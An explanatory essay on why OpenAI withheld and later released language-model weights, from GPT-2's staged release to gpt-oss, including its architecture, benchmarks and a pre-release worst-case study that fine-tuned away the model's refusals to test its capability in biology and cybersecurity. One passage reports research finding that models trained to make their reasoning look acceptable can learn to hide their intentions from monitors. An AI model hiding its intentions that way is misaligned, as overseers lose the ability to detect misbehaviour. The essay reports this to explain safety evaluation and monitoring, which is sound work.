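# OpenAI and open weights, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

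## Why did OpenAI stop releasing the weights of its language models?

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, withheld those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and returned to open-weight language models with gpt-oss in August 2025. Does the gpt-oss release count against the catch-up thesis, the claim that labs release weights mainly when they are behind and stop once they lead?

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model unobserved on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts they choose, to add skills or stop it from refusing requests.

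An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but the developer usually doesn't release the training data or training code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but can't rebuild it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed partner. Outsiders use it through a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets a paying developer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The company that runs an API can monitor the traffic, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. OpenAI later based much of its case for keeping models closed on this difference.

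### GPT-2, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though OpenAI estimated that only about half of its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar topics such as Brexit. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI feared that a model would make them much cheaper to do.

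OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger weights, the dataset and the training code. The 355-million-parameter model followed in May. (OpenAI's early posts gave the sizes of these two models as 117 and 345 million.) By then OpenAI was calling the procedure "staged release", which meant publishing a model family from smallest to largest over months and checking for harm between steps. Before each step it considered several factors, including how easily people could get coherent text from a model of a given size, how soon others would replicate it, and how OpenAI had seen people using the models. Selected partners got the larger models early. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

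*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) presents the evidence that OpenAI and its partners gathered, including research on whether readers believe what GPT-2 writes. In a first experiment, which OpenAI summarised in August 2019 in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples beforehand, as a disinformation team presumably would. The Cornell researchers then compared the model sizes, with about 200 respondents for each. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91, though the difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant.

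OpenAI took that small gap as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but it compares each model only with the one already public, so a long enough series of small improvements could justify almost any release. The survey also mostly didn't address the concern in the original announcement, which was how many convincing texts someone could produce and at what price. It measured how convincing individual texts were.

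Detection was less reassuring. OpenAI fine-tuned an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell the full GPT-2's output from human-written web text, and it was right about 95% of the time. A much simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest's, where guessing would give 50%. Even 95% accuracy is too low for screening posts on a large platform. If a platform carried a million human posts and ten thousand synthetic ones, a detector that erred one time in twenty on both would catch 9,500 of the synthetic posts but wrongly flag 50,000 human ones. OpenAI said a deployed system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more, and warned that fine-tuning the generator made detection even harder.

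The search for actual misuse found very little. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and saw people discussing what GPT-2 might do for them, but no misuse. In OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported some talk of spam and phishing and no sign of anyone writing the code to carry it out. Misuse was certainly possible: a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got usable synthetic propaganda for each. I would not read too much into the empty search, however

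A well-funded state operation would be unlikely to reveal itself on a public forum, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

By November, GPT-2 was also no longer exceptional. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and other groups had since released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still continued its staged release, writing that it wanted to give the field one complete example of the process. The order of events fits the catch-up thesis only loosely, because OpenAI had laid out the staged plan in May.

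### What two students at Brown showed

OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and that withholding the weights would at first limit how many did so and give the field time for discussion. In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version.

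Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they took the code of Grover, a text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets. Google supplied the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. By April 2023, people were downloading the dataset close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

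Gokaslan and Cohen argued that a delay protects nobody if a model is this easy to copy, and that defenders need strong generators to build detectors. The record on the first point is mixed. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and when it published its August update none had released a full-size model. That restraint worked until one capable group disagreed and released its own, after which OpenAI's refusal kept the full-size capability from no one. OpenAI had also published a paper describing its methods, which was nearly as useful as the weights to anyone who could pay $50,000 for a training run. To prevent copying, a lab would have to build something far more expensive or stop describing its methods, and OpenAI later did both.

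### Hype, closed science and a publication norm

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative academic reaction and a widespread suspicion that OpenAI wanted headlines. Axios's *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* also reported accusations of a media stunt, and noted that no major research group was known to have previously cited safety as a reason for keeping AI work secret. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that withholding models put academics at a big disadvantage, in an article reposted as The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). She also told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that it hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating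 the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding was right, but faulted OpenAI for hinting at dangers without providing a detailed analysis or giving academics access to check.

OpenAI said it was testing a publication norm. In its February announcement, it called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was correct, and pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated what to publish. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI had to create them because none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intent but questioned the publicity around the decision.

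Nothing OpenAI released settles whether it wanted publicity. Its attempt to make staged release a norm had some success. The Allen Institute and the start-up Hugging Face adopted similar approaches, and another start-up, AI21 Labs, published only the smaller version of its own generator. OpenAI did not use staged release for its next language model.

### GPT-3 and the API

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI offered it through an API, at first to a limited group of approved users, and did not publish its weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, while an API would also serve small ones. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas with an open model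 "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

The second reason, that small businesses could not run such large models themselves, is the weakest. It explains why OpenAI should offer an API, but a company can sell an API and also publish the weights. Letting a university run a model would not harm a small business that cannot. OpenAI's own wording also implies that some of the models behind the API were not very large, yet it released none of them. The other two reasons do apply to the weights, because publishing them would have let any cloud company sell the same service and put the models beyond OpenAI's control.

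OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 fairly strictly at first. It reviewed every application before it went live, asking who the users would be and how freely they could generate text, and it promised to cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). The list is close to the one it gave for GPT-2 in February 2019. But OpenAI had tried to judge GPT-2's potential harm before releasing the weights, whereas it kept GPT-3's weights and planned to deal with harm as it appeared.

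Microsoft got more than API access. In September 2020 it announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on a supercomputer that Microsoft hosted (Microsoft, 2020). The licence covered Microsoft's own products and services, and OpenAI (2020) stressed that API customers would notice no difference. But Microsoft now had an exclusive commercial claim on GPT-3, which made a later release of the weights harder to imagine.

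### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but disclosed the model's size. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the size too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers capabilities, limitations and safety, and identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It also omits the rest of the architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It said it would share more with selected third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the value of disclosure.

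Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (James Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and that many others wanted to build the same thing. He thought safety would matter more once models could easily do great harm. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

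This is the most candid explanation OpenAI gave in those years, and it comes close to what the catch-up thesis would predict of a leading lab. It also differs from the GPT-2 announcement, in which OpenAI cited only misuse. In 2020 OpenAI listed money first among its reasons, and in 2023 its chief scientist ranked competition ahead of safety as a reason.

Outsiders complained about the lost information more than about the missing weights. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what had gone into it. Others suspected that OpenAI feared copyright suits over its training data. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI hid it for much the same reason it hid the number of parameters. He conceded that if more people studied these models, everyone would learn more about them.

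### The email of January 2016

An email that Sutskever wrote seven years before the "We were wrong" remark makes OpenAI's decision to stop releasing weights look more like a plan than a change of mind. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's public launch, co-founder Elon Musk forwarded a message from a correspondent who warned that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger to the world. The correspondent linked to an essay about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI capability. The argument was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever has a lot of hardware and few scruples.

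Sutskever did not dispute this. He replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

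OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued the company, to show that he had never thought its mission required open-sourcing its most advanced AI (OpenAI, 2024). In the body of the post, OpenAI cut the quotation off just before the parenthesis about recruitment, but the attached emails include that part (transcribed by the GitHub user sdan, 2024).

Other messages from the period are consistent with Sutskever's. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, writes in November 2015 that the launch announcement should appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. In a March 2016 draft reply to a magazine's fact checker, he says that giving research away is best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Recruitment was urgent for the new non-profit. Sam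 Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had heard on launch day that Google's DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to his whole team.

The emails support part of the catch-up thesis. OpenAI's founders saw openness as useful to a newcomer that needed talent, and they expected to give it up. But Sutskever tied the change to how close the field was to powerful AI, and did not mention OpenAI's rank among its rivals. In early 2018, Musk forwarded a message from someone, whose name OpenAI redacted, who contradicted the thesis by treating being behind as a reason to close. The writer thought that a lab unable to compete with Google should worry about publishing, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a scale the lab could not match.

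### Weights that OpenAI kept releasing

While OpenAI kept the weights of its language models closed, it published those of CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. OpenAI (2024) counted both among its state-of-the-art models in a letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was collecting views on open weights. A lab that opened weights only when it was behind may not have released them. But neither was a flagship model, and the flagship models were the ones OpenAI sold through its API and ChatGPT.

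In the same letter, OpenAI defended keeping those models closed by citing its work with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It had cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI called both kinds of release useful and did not rule out open weights for capable models. But it said a developer should first test what a malicious user could turn the model into, including by fine-tuning, because safeguards that depend on the developer's servers no longer apply once the weights are public.

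## What brought OpenAI back to open weights in 2025, and what did it release?

In March 2023 Sutskever had called OpenAI's early openness a mistake. Altman said nearly the opposite on 31 January 2025, when someone asked him about releasing model weights during a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that it was not the company's highest priority. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the reply in full.

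Earlier that month the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed well, was cheap by the standards of the field, and had public weights. Another Reddit user asked whether R1 had changed Altman's plans. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), Altman called it a very good model and said that OpenAI would produce better ones but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years".

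Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, one with reasoning abilities. TMTPost's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025) quotes him as saying that other priorities had come first and that now "it feels important to do." OpenAI used a form on its website, *Open model feedback*, to ask developers what would make the model useful, and promised the model "in the coming months". Desmarais (2025) reported the plan as a response to pressure from DeepSeek and from Meta's open-weight Llama models.

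OpenAI then postponed the release twice. It had planned to release the model by the end of June, but Altman moved it to later in the summer because the research team had made unexpected progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again without setting another. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* has the post). Aidan Clark, who worked on the model, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, two days before GPT-5, its new closed flagship.

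### How 117 billion parameters fit on one chip

OpenAI released two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their names use rounded parameter counts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and 20.9 billion for the smaller. For any one token (a word or piece of a word), the larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters and the smaller one 3.6 billion.

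This is possible because both are mixture-of-experts models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the second part consists of many small networks called experts. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 128 experts in each, and the smaller has 24 layers with 32 in each. For each token, a component called the router scores every expert in the layer. The model runs only the four highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If the top four scores were 2, 1, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Training shapes the router and the experts together, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

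The figure of 5.1 billion follows from the sizes in the model card. The experts hold 114.7 billion of the larger model's parameters, and each token uses four of every 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion parameters. Attention adds just under 1 billion, and the table that turns the final result into a prediction of the next token adds about 0.6 billion.

Using fewer parameters per token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the whole model has to stay loaded. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. At that precision, the larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes, which would require three of the 80-gigabyte chips that data centres used widely in 2025.

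OpenAI fit gpt-oss-120b onto one chip by storing the experts' weights in a compressed format called MXFP4. Each weight takes 4 bits, and every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. At 4.25 bits each, the 114.7 billion expert weights take up about 61 gigabytes. The other 2.1 billion parameters stay at 16 bits and add about 4 gigabytes. The total of about 65 gigabytes matches the size of the published file, which the model card lists as 60.8 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte).

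About 15 gigabytes remain for the model's working data, most importantly the record of earlier tokens that attention uses, which can grow very large with long texts. OpenAI kept this record small by limiting half of the layers to the last 128 tokens and having the attention units in the remaining layers share records in groups of eight. Based on the dimensions in the model card, the record takes up roughly 5 gigabytes for the longest text the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens. Without the two measures, it would take up about 77 gigabytes, and the model would no longer fit.

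Such coarse rounding could easily damage a model, so OpenAI applied the format during post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This let the training adapt the model to the rounded weights. The compression also lets gpt-oss-20b run on a good home computer. The model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 48 without compression, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025).

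### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work without paying. The accompanying usage policy, as Hugging Face reproduced it, requires little more than that users obey the law. OpenAI also published the program that splits text into tokens, code for the models' chat format, and example code for running the models.

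OpenAI did not release the training data, the training code or the base models, which are the versions before post-training. GPT-2, by contrast, was a base model. Without the gpt-oss base models, researchers cannot compare versions to see what post-training changed, and developers who want to do their own post-training must start from a model that OpenAI has already trained to reason and to refuse some requests.

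Still, the model card is much more informative than the GPT-4 report, which omitted even the model's size. OpenAI disclosed the architecture in detail and the computing used: 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller. It was vaguer about the data. The models trained on trillions of tokens of text, mostly English, with a focus on science, mathematics and programming, and their knowledge ends in June 2024. Gokaslan and Cohen had a far more detailed description to work from when they rebuilt GPT-2's dataset.

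The disclosures probably did OpenAI little harm. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that OpenAI had built the models only from publicly known architectural components (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The more valuable knowledge was in the post-training. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company used a process similar to the one for o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models, with fine-tuning on examples followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for good answers. Anyone can download the weights this process produced, but they don't come with instructions for repeating it.

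Users can also read the models' full chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. OpenAI did not train the models to make this reasoning look acceptable, because its research had found that a model trained that way can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. OpenAI hoped outsiders would use the reasoning to build monitoring systems, and warned developers not to show it to their customers unfiltered.

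### OpenAI's own test results

OpenAI compared the two models only with three of its own closed reasoning models, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3. The table gives the scores from the model card, with the gpt-oss models at their highest reasoning effort.

| Test | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics (%) | 86.5* | 99.5 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
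| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions (%) | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | 49.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| Tau-Bench Retail, using tools in customer service (%) | 57.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 54.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (Elo rating) | 2073* | 2719 | 2706 | 2622 | 2516 |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in 14 languages (%) | 80.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 75.7 |

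*Without tools. The other models could run code in the mathematics test and use a terminal in the programming test.

The larger model beat o3-mini on every test, though o3-mini took two of them without tools, which makes those comparisons unfair. It came close to o4-mini on most tests but was clearly behind in software repair. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini at competitive programming and did better in competition mathematics, but its own charts show o4-mini ahead in both, slightly in mathematics and by about 100 points in programming. The model card's wording, that the model "approaches" o4-mini, is more accurate. Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests models independently, also placed gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3.

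These scores depend heavily on how long the model reasons. On the 2025 mathematics test without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest. Longer reasoning helped much less with science questions, where the score rose from 67.1% to 80.1%, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The gpt-oss models did poorly on factual questions when OpenAI tested them without web access. It used SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% of the questions right and 78.2% wrong. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong, declining to answer about one question in fifty. o4-mini was not much better, with 23.4% right and 75.0% wrong. The gap with o4-mini was larger on PersonQA,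 where gpt-oss-120b hallucinated on 49.1% of the questions, gpt-oss-20b on 53.2% and o4-mini on 36.1%. OpenAI attributed this to size, since smaller models store less knowledge, and noted that web access reduces the errors. But one of the main reasons to want open weights is to run a model on a disconnected machine, where web access isn't available.

### A release that OpenAI could not take back

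Once people had downloaded gpt-oss, OpenAI could no longer monitor its use, block users or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research agenda, describes open-weight models as ones that people can alter at will, use without oversight and spread irreversibly.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training data for gpt-oss and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. But people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models, so OpenAI also needed to test what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into.

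OpenAI judges such dangers under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets the safeguards a model needs based on its measured dangerous capabilities. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It could protect that product with monitoring and account bans, but those safeguards would not have applied to downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

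### The worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing, then training one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They did not test self-improvement because they judged the model to be far from the High level in that area.

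They wanted to know how capable the altered models would become, and how much that would add to what people could already download. To measure capability, they compared the models with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. To measure what the models would add, they compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

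In biology, the training raised scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The altered model still trailed o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and led by one point on the fourth, which covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Compared with human experts, it did worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally scored higher than the Chinese models, though often by a margin small enough to be noise. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with web access.

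The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" contests, where contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. On professional-level contests, the altered model improved by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes a series of connected steps, no model succeeded unaided. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

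Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the altered models did not reach High.

The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Correcting this flaw would probably strengthen their conclusion. But the conclusion also depended on timing. When SecureBio ran its tests, R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its altered model in biology. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June as planned, the model would have looked like a somewhat bigger step.

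Comparing a model only with what is already public can let small increases in risk add up, as with GPT-2 in 2019. This time the researchers raised the problem themselves and urged developers to consider absolute risk too. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test built from unpublished procedures. It also explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One of these was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of whether models can find errors in published laboratory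 procedures, because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test provided the same signal.

The reviewers had a narrow task. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask the reviewers about attackers with more resources than its study assumed, or about a legitimate company that retrained the model heavily for biology and published the result. Leaving out the company case seems a serious omission, because others could then use that company's work without spending millions of dollars themselves.

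METR's main objection was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for the High level. The study depends heavily on o3 being below that level, yet o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Readers told that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 therefore need to know how far o3 was from the High threshold and why one test should count for so much. OpenAI answered that it decides by "a holistic process" that also weighs threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning limits fixed before the tests, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had set them.

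METR reviewed the study under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but that it made one material cut at OpenAI's request. The cut passage, from METR's discussion of the criteria for High, compared an early draft of the study with the published version. OpenAI requested the cut because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential.

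## Was OpenAI leading or catching up when it released gpt-oss?

The catch-up thesis rests on a commercial argument. A lab with the best model can charge a high price for access, and it would lose that income if customers could download the model and run it themselves. A lab with a weaker model has little such income to lose. By giving the model away, it gains users, shows potential recruits what its researchers can do, and makes the leader compete with something free.

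About three weeks before the gpt-oss release, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs strategy at a Georgetown University research centre, argued that a leading lab has an "incredibly valuable asset" and little reason to hand it to competitors (Gordon, 2025, *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*). Followers who "can't compete at the frontier" can use an open release to show how advanced they are and to earn goodwill. Gordon's article gives the example of Baidu, which once led Chinese AI with its ERNIE models and opened them in 2025 to catch up with Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba also gives models away because it expects companies that use them to rent its cloud computers.

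### Ball and Lambert on the Chinese labs

In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted his thoughts on Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. The post started what The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) called the loudest policy debate since DeepSeek's breakthrough, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *On Kimi K3*. Ball wrote that Chinese companies open their models partly out of ideology and partly because they are behind and know that "very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China". He thought the Chinese government allowed this mostly because it underestimated AI, and to a lesser extent because China lacked the chips to serve customers and liked to export aggressively.

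Ball also said that open weights slow AI development, the claim that Chizhik (2026) singled out in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. He reasoned that free models deter investment in the next generation of data centres. A month earlier, in an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted, Ball had written that the labs make their money in the few months after a release, before the model falls behind the frontier and competition reduces their margins.

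Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models himself, replied in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He thinks most Chinese labs, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the best model possible, and that they first opened their weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. He agreed with Ball that strong open models leave the closed labs with less profit to reinvest and lower what investors will pay for a share of those labs. But Lambert considers this a net good, since cheap models spread AI through the economy, make power less concentrated in a few companies and leave more time to solve hard problems. Mowshowitz accepted the effect on profits but pointed to an opposing effect, that an open release helps everyone else catch up with the frontier.

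Ball and Lambert disagree less about motives than their quarrel suggests. Both think some labs give up little by opening their weights, Ball because the model is second-rate and Lambert because the lab is little known. Their accounts differ only for an obscure lab with the best model in the world, which would charge for access on Ball's reasoning but might still give the model away on Lambert's until it had a following. Neither account applies easily to OpenAI, which in August 2025 had the most famous product in the field. Ball also had an interest in the matter because he worked for a company whose margins open models reduce, though Mowshowitz notes that Ball's post was consistent with what he had written before he joined.

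### Three versions of the thesis

People who say that leaders close and followers open can mean quite different things.

The strict version of the claim is that leading labs never release weights, so one clear case of a leading lab doing so would refute it. OpenAI's CLIP and Whisper already looked like such cases, although neither was a language model.

The flagship version of the claim is that leading labs do not release the weights of their *strongest* models. It allows a leading lab to release any number of weaker models, as long as its best closed model is clearly better at the time. Only a leading lab that released its best model, or one very close to it, would refute the claim.

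The motive version is that labs release weights mainly because they are behind. If so, labs should release weights after they fall behind and stop once they recover. This is the most interesting version, but also the hardest to test, because outsiders can't observe a motive directly and a lab can lead in one market while trailing in another.

### OpenAI's rank in August 2025

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8. The table shows OpenAI's main models of August 2025 beside the best open models from its rivals. The ranges show Epoch AI's uncertainty about each score.

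| Model | Developer | Weights | Released (2025) | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 7 August | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Closed | 16 April | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Closed | 16 April | 146.5 | 143.4–153.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | Open | 25 July | 145.0 | 141.9–151.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Open | 28 May | 142.0 | 139.4–147.2 |
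| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 5 August | 140.6 | 135.5–146.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Open | 12 July | 140.4 | 137.1–145.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Open | 5 April | 133.0 | 130.3–137.3 |

GPT-5 gave OpenAI the lead among closed models. It scored above xAI's Grok 4 (147.1), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.2) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (144.3), though Epoch AI has no score for xAI's and Google's most expensive offerings, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. When gpt-oss came out on 5 August, OpenAI's best public model on the index was still o3, which was tied with Grok 4.

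OpenAI was roughly level with other developers of open models. The ranges for gpt-oss-120b and the three Chinese models overlap too much to rank them, but nothing in the index suggests that gpt-oss led. Kimi K2 scored nearly the same without using long reasoning. The first version of R1, which drew wide attention in January, scores 139.7. So about six months after R1, OpenAI published a model of roughly the same general ability, though with less than a fifth as many parameters. OpenAI had been selling o1, which has a slightly higher score, since the previous December.

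The evidence that gpt-oss-120b trailed OpenAI's own flagship is much stronger. GPT-5 is about nine and a half points ahead, and its lowest plausible score is above the highest plausible score for gpt-oss-120b.

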